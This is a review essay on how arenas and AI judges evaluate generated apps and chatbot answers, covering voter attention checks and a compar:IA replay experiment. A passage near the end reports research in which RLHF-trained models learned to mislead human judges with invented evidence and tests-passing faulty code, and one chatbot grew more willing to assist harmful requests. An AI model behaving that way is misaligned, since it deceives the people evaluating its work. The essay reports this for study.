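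The size of the improvement depended on the kind of program. For the 13 judges that gained, seeing the results added about 14 points on diagrams and only about 3 on web design. A Mermaid diagram is written as a list of boxes and arrows, and the drawing made from that list is all there is to judge. A web page has more to it than its first screen, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their judges saw only initial screenshots. The experiment therefore compares reading code with looking at screenshots, and doesn't test whether using a program changes the verdict.

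Agreement with votes also can't show whether running a program makes a verdict more accurate. The voters in these battles had run the code, so a judge that sees the results has some of the same evidence and would predict their votes better even if the votes were poor. Testing accuracy requires pairs in which one program is known to be right.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested AI judges on pairs of solutions to programming problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect solution written by GPT-4. When the judges could only read the code, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the correct solution 31% of the time, and a stronger set-up called ArenaHard did so 38% of the time. Both did worse than chance, apparently because they favored the style of GPT-4's code. When the judges could also run code, those rates rose to 71% and 72%. Running the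 program corrected wrong verdicts here, but the judges were AI models, and the problems had definite right answers, unlike a request for a nice-looking travel site.

### Judges that watch a program in use

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the second step in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. Most of the team work at Arena, which supplied the votes. They took 6,858 battles from Code Arena in July 2026, leaving out ties, failed builds and votes cast after less than one minute or more than ten minutes. With ties excluded, random guessing would be right half the time.

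An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model chosen partly for its low price, opened each app and took up to 30 actions, such as clicking, dragging and pressing keys. After each action, it saw the updated screen before choosing the next one. In games, the software froze the clock while the agent was thinking so that it wouldn't lose before making a move. The judge then predicted the human vote from one of three sets of evidence: the code, the code with a screenshot of the opening page, or both of these with a recording of the agent's session. Each judge saw every battle twice, with the sides swapped, to cancel any preference for the first answer.

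Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of votes when given the code alone, 67.6% with the screenshot and 69.1% with the recording. Seeing the program therefore added 2.0 points, and seeing it in use added another 1.5. The other judge, GPT-5.6 Luna itself, showed no significant difference between the three. Chi and colleagues speculate that Luna is tuned for code and makes poor use of images, since it did well from the code alone and did worse when they added even one screenshot.

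The benefit varied with the kind of app. Across 28 combinations of seven app categories and four ways of judging, the recording did significantly better than the screenshot in 14, did worse in one and made no clear difference in 13. Simulations gained the most, 2.8 points on average, followed by games with 1.7. A still picture leaves out the most in these two categories, since what matters is how things move and respond.

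Chi and colleagues also trained reward models on votes, giving the models the same kinds of evidence. One set of experiments used only games. The table shows how often models of three sizes matched the votes in 3,327 game battles left out of the training data.

| Size of reward model | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
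| 9 billion | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| 27 billion | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

The recording improved agreement with votes by about 1.5 percentage points over the code at every model size. In further tests on the same battles, this gain seemed to come from the images, since the agent's written notes on what it was doing added nothing. Longer recordings helped, but sharper screenshots did not. A 9-billion-parameter model that saw no code matched 64.4% of votes from the first frame of the recording, 67.8% from the first four frames and 69.3% from all 26. About 70% of the improvement therefore came by the fourth frame, when the session had barely begun. This suggests that seeing a game respond at all helps a judge more than watching a long session, at least for judges of this size.

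The agent's skill also mattered, and recordings of poor play can be less useful than no recordings. When the researchers swapped in recordings made by a weaker agent, the 9-billion-parameter model's agreement fell from 70.2% to 67.4%, below the 68.6% that a model of that size reached from code alone.

### Finding and repairing broken features

A vote records a preference, and people can prefer a program that doesn't work. Chi and colleagues therefore built a second test, which checks whether particular features of a game work. They based it on 67 sessions in which Arena's users had built games with an AI agent and complained along the way. If a user wrote that the player fell through platforms, the complaint became a requirement that the player can stand on platforms. An AI model drafted the requirements and a person checked them against the games. The final list had 323 requirements that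 the games failed and 89 that they met.

The judge had to label each feature as working, broken or impossible to verify. Judges that could only inspect the code were right about 91.0% of the working features and 63.0% of the broken ones. With the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges that could also play the game were right about 92.1% and 71.1%. Almost all of the difference is in the broken features. Code that looks right tends to pass inspection, as the argument for running programs predicts. Even when it could play the game, the judge failed to recognise more than a quarter of the broken features.

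The paper's headline figures for this test, 77.0% and 81.6%, are plain averages of the results for working and broken features. Broken features were much more common in the list, so the judges got closer to 69% and 76% of all 412 labels right. The list also somewhat favours play, because it consists of things that players had noticed and complained about. A list drawn up by security reviewers would contain faults that are easier to see in the code. Both kinds of judge did badly when they had to find the faults without a list.

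Play helped more with repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna had five rounds to fix the games with broken features, checking its own work after each round. It repaired 55.4% of the broken features when it checked by reading the code and 75.5% when it checked by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol then played the games to judge which repairs had succeeded. This might have favoured repairs checked by playing, but the advantage remained when Sol judged from the code alone. Luna was also more realistic about its own success when it checked by playing.

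### Training a model on recordings instead of code

The last experiment in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* used a reward model's scores to train a website generator, the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The generator wrote sites for about 14,000 requests. In one version of the experiment, the reward model read each site's code. In the other, it saw no code and scored a recording of a simple program clicking at random on visible buttons, links and text fields. The requests included no games, because random clicking can't play them. Both versions applied the same penalties to sites that failed to build or load.

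The generator trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained on code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% of the other's. Reward models that read code are known to favour longer code, so a generator can raise its score by writing more. This probably explains the difference in length, since a recording doesn't show how long the code is. Shorter programs may also build more reliably because they have fewer places for an error, although the experiment did not test this.

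Chi and colleagues describe the two generators' sites as comparable in quality, so the gain over training on code lies in the length and the builds. Counting only sites that worked, the generator trained on recordings raised its win rate against the untrained model by 6.7 points. An automated judge calibrated to Arena's votes produced that figure, and no people voted. The published settings list a single training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

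### Mixed results from other judges

Two other projects tested automated judges on evidence from use, and their results conflict. In *Cookie-Bench*, people ranked the outputs of four models for each of 132 requests. When comparing two outputs, the AI evaluator agreed with the human ranking 53.8% of the time from code alone, 56.7% with one screenshot added, and 61.6% after a full session with the app. Using the app therefore raised agreement by 4.9 points over the screenshot, more than three times the gain for Gemini 3 Flash.

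Two details make this result harder to interpret. The session helped slightly more on static pages, such as marketing sites, than on interactive ones (5.5 points against 4.6). If it helped mainly by exposing faults in buttons and game mechanics, interactive pages should have gained more. And when the evaluator gave scores during the session instead of at the end, agreement fell to 40.6%, far below the result from reading the code. Yang and colleagues built their evaluator to wait because they expected an early score to bias its view of everything that followed. The fall fits that explanation, and it means that how a judge handles evidence can matter more than how much it gets.

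*WEBDEVJUDGE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from having an agent use the apps. Software experts re-judged 654 battles from WebDev Arena, using a checklist for each request. An agent then operated each app according to the checklist and reported which items had passed. It agreed with the experts in 60.6% of battles. The best model that graded each app from code, without operating it, agreed in 63.9%, and the best one that compared the two apps directly agreed in 70.3%. The agent made mistakes in carrying out the steps and often marked a feature as missing because it had failed to use it. This is consistent with the games experiment, where a weaker agent's recordings did harm, though agents have become much better at using computers since 2025.

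Judges that saw only screenshots, without the code, did no better on these battles. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports low agreement for all of them and suggests that some preferences depend on how an app behaves or whether it does what the user asked.

### Rating one app alone and rating two side by side

*From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) used people instead of AI judges to compare three commercial tools that turn a description into a complete app: Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. Each tool received the same 96 requests, such as one for a medication reminder. Each participant opened one app on its own, carried out a set task, such as adding the drug Lisinopril for 9:00 a.m., and rated the app's clarity and ease of use on a five-point scale. The participant did the same task in a second app, then saw both apps side by side and said which was easier, more trustworthy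 and better looking. The analysis covers 205 people who passed a screening test.

| Tool | Ease of use, rated alone (out of 5) | Share of comparisons won on ease |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | 3.85 | 26.0% |
| Bolt | 3.81 | 31.7% |
| Firebase Studio | 3.68 | 42.5% |

The comparisons ranked the tools in exactly the reverse order of their ratings in isolation. The shares are low because about a third of the comparisons were ties. In the Bradley–Terry model that Ortiz and colleagues fitted to the comparisons, Firebase's lead over Replit on ease equals about 47 points on the arena scale.

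When people rated the apps one at a time, however, the scores were very close. Replit's lead over Bolt could easily have been due to chance, and the only significant difference was Bolt's lead over Firebase. The best-supported part of the reversal is therefore that people rated Firebase slightly below Bolt when they saw the apps one at a time and clearly above it when they saw them together.

Ortiz and colleagues say that the ranking emerges "when users move beyond static observation to functional interaction." Their design doesn't support this, because participants had already completed a task in each app before they gave any rating. Both verdicts followed use, and the difference between them was whether a competing app was on the screen.

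There are several possible reasons for the reversal. One is that comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, which is the paper's view when it calls comparisons the only reliable method. Another is that the two analyses covered different apps. The ratings in isolation include apps whose rival failed to load, while the comparisons include only the 1,071 pairs in which both apps appeared, about half of the total. A third is that seeing two apps side by side draws attention to looks. Firebase also won most often on visual appeal, with 45.5%, and people's general impression of the screen may have influenced their answers about ease. The study has no independent measure of ease, such as time per task or completion rate, so it can't show which verdict was right.

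The main authors work for Quome, a company that funded the study and hosted the apps on its own cloud service. Quome's software also generates apps. The paper mentions some of them when describing how the team deployed the apps, but the published comparison leaves them out. The paper discloses the funding, but it is still a reason to want someone else to repeat the study.

### What is known about people

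Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) compared verdicts before and after use more directly in *Is beautiful really usable?*. They built four versions of one online shop, combining good or poor looks with good or poor usability. Eighty people each rated one version before and after using it to find certain items. Looks did not affect how usable people thought the shop was, but usability affected how they rated its looks after using it. If the same happens in arenas, even a vote based on appearance could change once the voter has tried the program. In some other experiments, however, good looks raised ratings of usability even after people had used the system.

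Designers sometimes ask people to judge a website's usability from a screenshot, but one study concluded, as its title states, that *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*. However, the people in these studies judged one site at a time rather than voting between two.

People can still disagree about which program is better after using both. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with design training which of two working websites was more usable. The participants had to open each site in a full window, and they clicked around before answering. Their agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because one model had made both sites from the same request, so the differences were often small.

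Li and colleagues had two experts use both apps in each of 100 WebDev Arena battles and judge them again. Excluding ties, the experts chose the same winner as the original voter 77.4% of the time. The arena had not recorded whether the original voters used the apps, so it is impossible to tell how many of the disagreements came from a careless look rather than a difference in taste.

No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle this. It would randomly assign voters to two groups that judge the same battles, one with working programs and the other with only screenshots or code. If the groups voted differently, that would show that use changes verdicts. Showing that use improves verdicts would also require a standard other than votes, such as the lists of working and broken features that Chi and colleagues compiled for games.

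## How can an arena tell whether a voter looked before voting?

A vote alone doesn't show whether the voter examined both outputs, so operators and researchers rely on indirect checks. They time votes, require people to look before voting, log what people do, show the same pair twice, test whether one person's choices are consistent with each other, and include comparisons that have an obvious right answer.

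Most of these checks are good at catching people who click at random but much worse at catching people who glance at both outputs and pick the prettier one. The people who glance do more damage.

### What inattentive votes do to the scores

Suppose model A writes better programs than model B and wins 70% of their battles when voters examine both programs. That is a lead of 147 points. Now let a share s of the voters be inattentive, and let A win a share q of their votes. A's overall win rate is then

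(1 − s) × 70% + s × q

If 30% of voters choose at random, q, the share of their votes that go to A, is 50%, so A wins 64% of the battles and leads by 100 points. If those 30% instead judge by looks alone and pick B 80% of the time because its programs look better, q is 20%, A wins 55%, and its lead shrinks to 35 points.

| Share of inattentive voters | A's lead if they vote at random | A's lead if they vote on looks |
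|---|---|---|
| 0% | 147 | 147 |
| 10% | 131 | 108 |
| 20% | 115 | 70 |
| 30% | 100 | 35 |
| 40% | 85 | 0 |
| 50% | 70 | −35 |

Voters who go by looks reverse the order once they make up more than 40% of the total, while random voters never do.

A check can remove many inattentive votes without changing the result much. Suppose 15% of voters choose at random and another 15% go by looks, which gives A a lead of 67 points. Removing all the random voters raises the lead to 79, while removing all the voters who go by looks raises it to 119.

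### Time before vote

The simplest check is to measure the time between when both outputs are ready and when the vote arrives. For the Code Arena dataset they used to test automated judges, Chi and colleagues kept only votes cast between 60 seconds and 10 minutes after the models finished. The median time was 188 seconds and the mean was 230. The paper describes this as time users spent interacting with the websites, but it was measured from the models' last message to the vote, so it includes any time the voter spent doing something else.

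A voter can pass this filter by starting a battle, reading email in another tab for three minutes and then picking the left-hand app. Total time also doesn't show how voters divided it between the two apps. A total of 188 seconds could mean 94 seconds with each app, or three minutes with one and eight seconds with the other.

The filter also discards good votes, because a quick vote can be right when one app is visibly broken. Suppose models A and B write equally good programs, except that B's open to a blank screen in one battle out of five. A should win 60% of the time and lead by 70 points. If voters vote on the blank-screen battles within ten seconds and the filter drops every vote cast in under a minute, only the even battles remain and A's lead disappears. Chi and colleagues also removed apps that failed to build, which suits a dataset for comparing working apps. On a leaderboard, the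 same rules would hide a real difference between models.

The upper limit has a similar drawback. It removes votes from tabs that people left open, but also votes from people who play a chess game to the end before deciding.

The minimum viewing time should depend on the length of the outputs. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a small arena for chatbots trained by AI agents. The arena counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and discarded all votes from a browser if most of them failed this test. After this and other cleaning, such as leaving out the organisers' own votes, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) remained in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in the second, so the effect of the time rule alone is unclear.

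No such rule exists for programs, because the length of the code is a poor guide to how long an app takes to test. The median website in the Code Arena dataset has 1,540 lines of code, more than a voter is likely to read before voting.

Some studies time whole sessions instead of single votes. Ortiz and colleagues compared three app-building tools and dropped participants who spent less than 12.5 minutes on a survey with a 15-minute limit. They also dropped anyone who completed 20 or more comparisons, which leaves at most 45 seconds on average to try two apps and answer all the questions about them.

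Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, excluded idle time by having their 20 participants stop a timer whenever they left and restart it when they returned. Each participant judged 600 pairs of generated phone screens in 2.5 to 4 hours of active time, which averaged 15 to 24 seconds per pair. This method depends on honesty, which is easier to expect from 20 paid participants than from anonymous visitors. An arena can automate part of it, because a web page can pause the clock when its tab is hidden. That excludes time spent reading email in another tab, but not time spent out of the room with the page still open.

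### Making people look before they vote

An arena can also prevent quick votes instead of deleting them later. Code Arena does this by requiring previews. UI-Bench, a comparison of website builders by Jung and colleagues, has a stricter rule that requires full-screen viewing, but a person can open a site in full screen and never scroll to the bottom.

Arenas for sound block voting until people have played both outputs. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where the voting buttons unlock only after the user has listened to each of two generated tracks for at least 4 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* requires 3 seconds of listening to each generated voice, and TTS Arena's *Voting* page also requires people to hear enough of each clip before voting.

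A contributor to TTS Arena proposed a stricter rule, *Await playback of samples before allowing to vote*, which would keep the buttons locked until both clips had finished. The contributor was concerned that people who recognise their favourite system's voice vote for it without hearing the other. A minimum of a few seconds before voting does little to prevent this, because a listener can recognise a voice almost at once. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a study in which people assessed recorded conversations with voice assistants, used a similar rule, accepting answers only after 80% of each recording had played.

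Data on voluntary listening suggest that a short minimum listening time can leave much of a clip unheard. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recorded how long 31 annotators listened to each generated clip while comparing 4,027 pairs. The median listening time was 13.5 seconds and the mean was 22.8, while the median clip lasted 30 seconds. Most annotators decided before a clip ended. A listener who stops at 13.5 seconds would miss an unstable rhythm at 0:20, which the study's guidelines give as an example of a fault worth reporting.

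Clip length was only weakly correlated with listening time (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Ma and colleagues conclude that annotators adjust their effort to the difficulty of the comparison, but the listening times would look similar if people decided on a first impression.

A minimum time before voting gives voters some exposure to the outputs, but it also makes careless voters harder to identify. Without a minimum, a three-second vote is a sign of carelessness. When the button is locked, the same voter waits for it to unlock and then votes, so the operator can't tell from the timing who would have rushed.

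Asking voters to do a task before they vote demands more of them than making them wait. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) had ten volunteers compare 24 pairs of charts. Before seeing the two charts together, each volunteer saw them one at a time and rated each for readability, precision and appearance. The researchers used these ratings to make volunteers engage with each chart and did not analyse them. Volunteers spent an average of 148 seconds per pair, and a questionnaire afterwards asked how engaged and how tired they had been.

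The set tasks in the study by Ortiz and colleagues served a similar purpose. A person can still claim to have done a task, but rating its difficulty is harder without trying it. Set tasks work when researchers choose the requests in advance, but in an open arena the operator would have to invent a suitable task for whatever app the visitor asked for.

The time people spend varies widely with what they are judging and how.

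| What people compared | Time spent |
|---|---|
| Web apps (Chi and colleagues) | median 188 seconds per pair |
| Charts (Bakshi and colleagues) | mean 148 seconds per pair |
| Phone screens (Peng and colleagues) | 15–24 seconds per pair |
| Music clips (Ma and colleagues) | median 13.5 seconds per clip |

The figure for web apps is partly a product of the filter, since Chi and colleagues had already removed every vote under a minute.

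### What an arena can log

An audio arena can require voters to listen before voting because the audio player is part of its own page, which can record every press of play and pause. Kim and colleagues store the times of these presses and the total listening time for each track. An arena for programs can't track use this way because each app runs in an isolated iframe.

When someone clicks on an ordinary web page, the browser passes the click event from the clicked button up through the elements that contain it to the top of the document, so a script there can register every click on the page. A framed app is a separate document, so its events never reach the arena's page. The same-origin policy also stops the arena's script from listening for clicks inside the frame.

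From outside the frame, the arena's page can detect that the frame has loaded, that the pointer has moved over it, and that it has gained keyboard focus, usually at the first click. After that, the page can't distinguish a voter who plays a game for three minutes from one who clicks once and leaves the room. Pausing the clock when the page detects no activity would penalise the player, because all their key presses go to the game.

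The arena can count clicks, key presses and scrolling with a short script inside the app. It can add this script because it supplies the starter project that holds the model's code. The script sends the counts to the outer page with postMessage, a browser function for sending messages between pages of different origins. It should report that someone pressed a key but not which one, because voters may type private information into the app.

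The arena can't treat these reports as proof, because the script shares a document with the model's code, which may interfere with it by accident. For example, games often stop key presses from travelling further up the page so that the arrow keys don't scroll it, and a script listening at the top could miss them. The app could also send false reports.

Activity is also hard to interpret. A marketing page may need only scrolling, while a chess game needs dozens of clicks. A broken button may get more clicks than a working one because people press it again. The logs are most useful for identifying voters who didn't try the outputs, such as someone who chose between two games without pressing a key or clicking in either.

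### Repeated pairs and circular choices

Another kind of check tests whether people's answers are consistent, without looking at what they do on the screen. The simplest version shows someone the same pair twice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Each specialist compared 612 pairs of paintings on five qualities, such as composition and use of colour, and could not answer until a pair had been on the screen for 10 seconds. Each specialist's median time per pair was between 21 and 28 seconds.

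The specialists saw thirty of the pairs again, with at least ten others in between, and repeated their earlier answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. They could choose either painting or a tie, so someone clicking at random would match about a third of the time.

Thirty pairs are enough to identify someone who clicks at random but too few to rank careful people. If each pair counts as one answer, a person who is consistent 85% of the time could easily score from 72% to 98%. Having five answers per pair narrows that range somewhat. Honest people also change their minds when two items are almost equally good, so a low score can result from hard pairs.

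Showing a voter the same pair twice does not catch people who judge by looks, because someone who always picks the more colourful app will give the same answer both times. Someone who always picks the left-hand app will also be consistent, unless the arena swaps the sides the second time, in which case they will contradict their earlier vote on every repeated pair.

The conditions of the second showing also matter. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their participants to return to 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. The participants kept 92.7% of their choices, a higher rate than most of the painting specialists had. However, they could see their earlier choice and had to write a reason for it. It is easier to stand by a visible answer than to reach it again, so the high rate is weak evidence of attention.

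An arena can also check a voter's consistency across three items, without repeating a pair. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z, and choosing Z over X makes the preferences circular. Without ties, three votes can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so someone clicking at random produces circular preferences 25% of the time.

If a voter has a clear order in mind but gets each vote wrong with probability e, the chance that a triple is circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) is e × (1 − e). If 30% of a person's votes are random and the rest are correct, half of the random votes will be wrong, so e is 15% and about 13% of triples will be circular. Zhao and colleagues found rates between 0.10% and 4.47%, depending on the specialist, and the highest corresponds to about 9% random votes. The conversion is rough because the specialists could also declare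 ties, and real mistakes cluster among close pairs.

Like repeated pairs, the test misses a voter who ranks apps by colour, because those votes never form a circle. It is also hard to use in an open arena, where the visitor writes the request and sees only two outputs. The arena would have to generate three outputs and ask for three votes. Repeating a pair is awkward there too, because visitors would recognise their own request.

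Zhao and colleagues also flagged the specialists whose rankings differed most from the group's, but after a review they excluded nobody. That makes sense, because a person can look carefully and still disagree with the majority, and removing dissenters would make the remaining judges seem more reliable than they are.

### Comparisons with a known answer

The most direct test is a control item, which is a comparison with a known answer. Ortiz and colleagues began their survey with one in which participants had to search for information about Albert Einstein, first on Wikipedia's front page and then on a page that failed to load. To pass, participants had to report that the first page had appeared and the second had not, give the first at least neutral ratings, and say in the side-by-side comparison that only the first had appeared.

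| Stage | Participants | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 828 | 4,410 |
| After the limits on time and number of comparisons | 404 | 3,751 |
| After the broken-page test | 205 | 1,986 |

The paper's main text gives a starting number of 282 recruits, not the table's 828, without explaining the difference. Screening kept 73% of participants if 282 is correct, but only 25% if 828 is. The table is probably more reliable because it accounts for each stage.

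The two stages removed different kinds of people. The 424 who failed the time and number limits had made fewer than two comparisons each on average, so many of them had probably given up early. The 199 who failed the broken-page test had made about nine each. They had worked through the survey, and a filter based on time alone would have kept them.

The survey also asked whether each app had appeared on the screen. Participants who passed the test said yes for 69% of the apps they opened. Those who failed it said yes for 81%, a figure calculated from the published counts, which suggests that some of them may have been clicking "yes" without looking. But the comparison is not conclusive, because the test selected people who were willing to answer "no". An automated check found that about three-quarters of the apps loaded, which is between the two groups' figures and so doesn't show which group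 was right.

RSI Arena hid control battles, in which one of the two answers was off-topic, among the ordinary ones. Voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102 controls in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Someone who picks a side at random passes half the time, so the first round's 2% failure rate suggests that about 4% of its votes were random. With so few controls, the true share could be as high as 14%.

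That result is reassuring only about voters who don't look at all. Noticing an off-topic answer or a page that fails to load takes a few seconds, so neither control would catch a voter who only glances at both outputs.

Catching a voter who judges outputs by appearance without trying them would take a harder control, such as a good-looking chess game whose pieces don't move, shown beside a plain one that works. None of these studies used one. The games that Chi and colleagues labelled feature by feature would be suitable, because they include broken versions and later versions that users confirmed were fixed. A voter who chose the broken version probably hadn't played both. Controls also use up votes, and regular visitors may learn to recognise them, so an arena would need a steady supply of new ones.

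Some operators screen voters instead of votes. TTS Arena accepts votes only from accounts at least 30 days old, which makes it harder to vote many times under new names. Jung and colleagues chose their 194 experts by hand and gave each a login code. They asked each expert for 60 votes in two sessions of 30, preferably a day apart to limit the effect of tiredness. The experts cast 4,075 votes, an average of 21 each, which is less than one full session.

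This kind of selection keeps out bots and pranksters, but it doesn't show whether an expert was paying attention to a particular pair. Jung and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs also avoided showing experts pairs they had already judged, which makes the comparisons more varied but leaves few repeated pairs for testing consistency.

### Attentive people can still be wrong

A voter can pass every one of these checks and still be mistaken, and training on votes can make such mistakes more common. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward to stand in for human approval, and then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The answers were either responses to questions about a long text or solutions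 to programming problems.

After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of trying.

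The time limits in that experiment fall within the window of 60 seconds to 10 minutes that Chi and colleagues used for Code Arena, so the same filter would have kept most of these mistaken judgments. The experiment differed from Code Arena in that people judged one answer at a time, mostly by reading, and the models were from 2024. Using a running app also exposes some errors that are hard to find in code. But a program that passes the few tests a person thinks of is much like an app whose main button works but whose other features don't.

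RSI Arena provides later evidence from votes that had passed attention checks. Ten AI agents had each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots then did better with voters, measured against a fixed reference model and adjusted for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points. Scores on capability benchmarks barely changed, with a median gain of 2% of the gap between the base model and the reference. Gains with voters and gains on benchmarks were unrelated across the ten chatbots. One chatbot also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

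These results do not prove that the voters were misled, because the chatbots may have become more pleasant or useful in ways that benchmarks do not measure. Wen and colleagues could tell persuasion from improvement because all their questions had correct answers, but many arena requests do not.

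## Does the way an answer appears on screen change the vote?

The way an answer appears on screen can change the vote by a wide margin. In the best evidence available, the same text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when voters watched it appear gradually, and 29% when it appeared all at once. That is a drop of about 200 points on the arena scale, nearly eight times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Attention checks would not catch the problem, because a voter can read both answers in full and still be swayed.

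The evidence comes from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and from a fault in its software.

### compar:IA and its designers' expectations

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024 to teach people about AI models and to collect preference data in French, which is scarce. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that about 89% of the prompts are in French and that schools and universities use the site widely. The service is expanding, with pilots in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark, according to its home page.

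A comparison works much as it does on Arena, but visitors can also pick a suggested prompt. They can give either answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or cast a final vote for one model or for a tie. They can also explain their choice with labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". When the site reveals the models' names, it also estimates how much energy they used. Visitors don't need an account, so the operators don't know voters' ages or occupations.

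The published data up to May 18, 2026 contain 149,209 final votes and 92,841 thumbs reactions. Termignon and colleagues reported 250,000 votes in February, and the home page showed 226,277 in June. Both figures probably include reactions, although they don't agree with each other. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026) explains that the site's ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model to both votes and reactions. It describes the scores as measures of users' preferences, not factual accuracy. The ranking covered 112 models in mid-June.

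Termignon and colleagues listed response speed as a possible source of bias in the votes. They thought a fast answer could seem more fluent or reliable, and a slow one could lose votes regardless of its content.

### A stored answer in place of a new one

It is hard to test whether speed affects votes by comparing fast answers with slow ones, because they differ in other ways. Long answers take longer to write, difficult questions get long answers, and models that reason before answering are both slow and strong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) avoided this problem in *Worth the Wait?* by using a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide people into groups almost as a controlled experiment would.

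On March 16, 2026, compar:IA began storing first answers to save money. When a user sent a prompt that one of the two models had recently answered for someone else, the software chose at random whether to ask the model for a fresh answer or replay a stored one. It chose separately for each of the two answers. The software kept up to five answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them 48 hours after their last use.

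Fresh answers streamed, meaning that the text appeared on screen as the model produced it. To make replays of stored answers look the same, the software sent them in pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each. A longer text had about fifteen pieces, so its replay should have taken about three seconds. But the server read both answers together and stopped waiting for the slower one as soon as the other produced some text, which cut the replay's pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts. As a result, one side of the screen filled almost at once, usually while the other was still streaming. The developers fixed the fault in October 2026.

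### Why the draw supports a causal reading

When replays are assigned at random, the visitors who get them and the questions they ask should be no different from the rest, so any consistent difference in votes must come from the replay. This holds only among answers that could have been replays. Common questions were more likely to have a stored answer, so comparing all replays with all fresh answers would confuse the effect of the delivery with the effect of the type of question.

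Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the pair of models and the week. The week matters because replays made up 42% of eligible answers until April 5 and 74% afterwards. The operators probably changed a setting, which would explain the jump.

The draw between replayed and fresh answers was checked in several ways. Of the replayed answers, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer from the same model word for word, and most of the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data. For the same model and prompt, whether an answer was replayed was unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen. Replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones.

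The weakest step is deciding which fresh answers could have been replays, since the public data mark only the replays. Chen and colleagues reconstructed this from the conversation logs using the site's own matching rule and found 11,699 eligible answers. They left out the 6% of replays with no earlier answer in the logs. Two stricter definitions of eligibility gave nearly the same effect on votes, although one left only 202 votes.

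### What happened to the votes

In the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22%. The main estimate, from all 1,005 decisive votes with at least one eligible answer, is that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 34). The effect was 30.3 points in battles where both answers were eligible, so delivery was random on both sides.

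A second comparison used 265 stored texts that had each received at least one decisive vote as a fresh answer and at least one as a replay. These texts won 57% of the time when fresh and 29% when replayed. The gap barely changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the opposing model, the length of its answer and whether that answer was also a replay. A replay always came after the fresh version of its text, so this comparison was not randomized as the draw was, but it does rule out worse texts as the reason replays lost.

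Voters explained their choices in terms of content. The table shows how a replay changed the labels voters gave an answer, relative to the answer beside it.

| Label | Same prompt | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 points | −23.2 points |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The difference for "useful" in the first column could be due to chance, but the others are clear. Voters marked replays incorrect more often than fresh answers, even though the text was the same. They may not have believed that the replays contained more errors, since people choose these labels along with the vote and may use them to justify it.

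The size of the effect depends on how a ranking counts ties, and over a third of votes in these conversations were ties. With ties counted as half a win, as in Chatbot Arena's original method, a replay lowered an answer's score by 15.9 points, equivalent to about 110 points on the arena scale.

Replays can distort a leaderboard when they make up a larger share of some models' answers than of others'. Roughly 7% of first answers in this period were replays. If that share were the same for every model, the ranking would hardly change. But if one model's share were 10 percentage points higher than that of an equally good model, its share of the decisive votes between them would be about 2.6 percentage points lower, and its rating would be 18 points below the other's. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much replays changed compar:IA's leaderboard.

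### Slower answers do not lose votes, but they end conversations

Chen and colleagues tested whether slowness itself impresses people, as the replay result might suggest, by examining 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed normally. They compared the time each answer took with the usual time for that model and that amount of text.

Part of the variation in speed came from congestion. When a model's host has a busy day, all of that model's answers slow down, whatever the visitor asked. Chen and colleagues isolated this part using the delays other visitors had with the same model that day.

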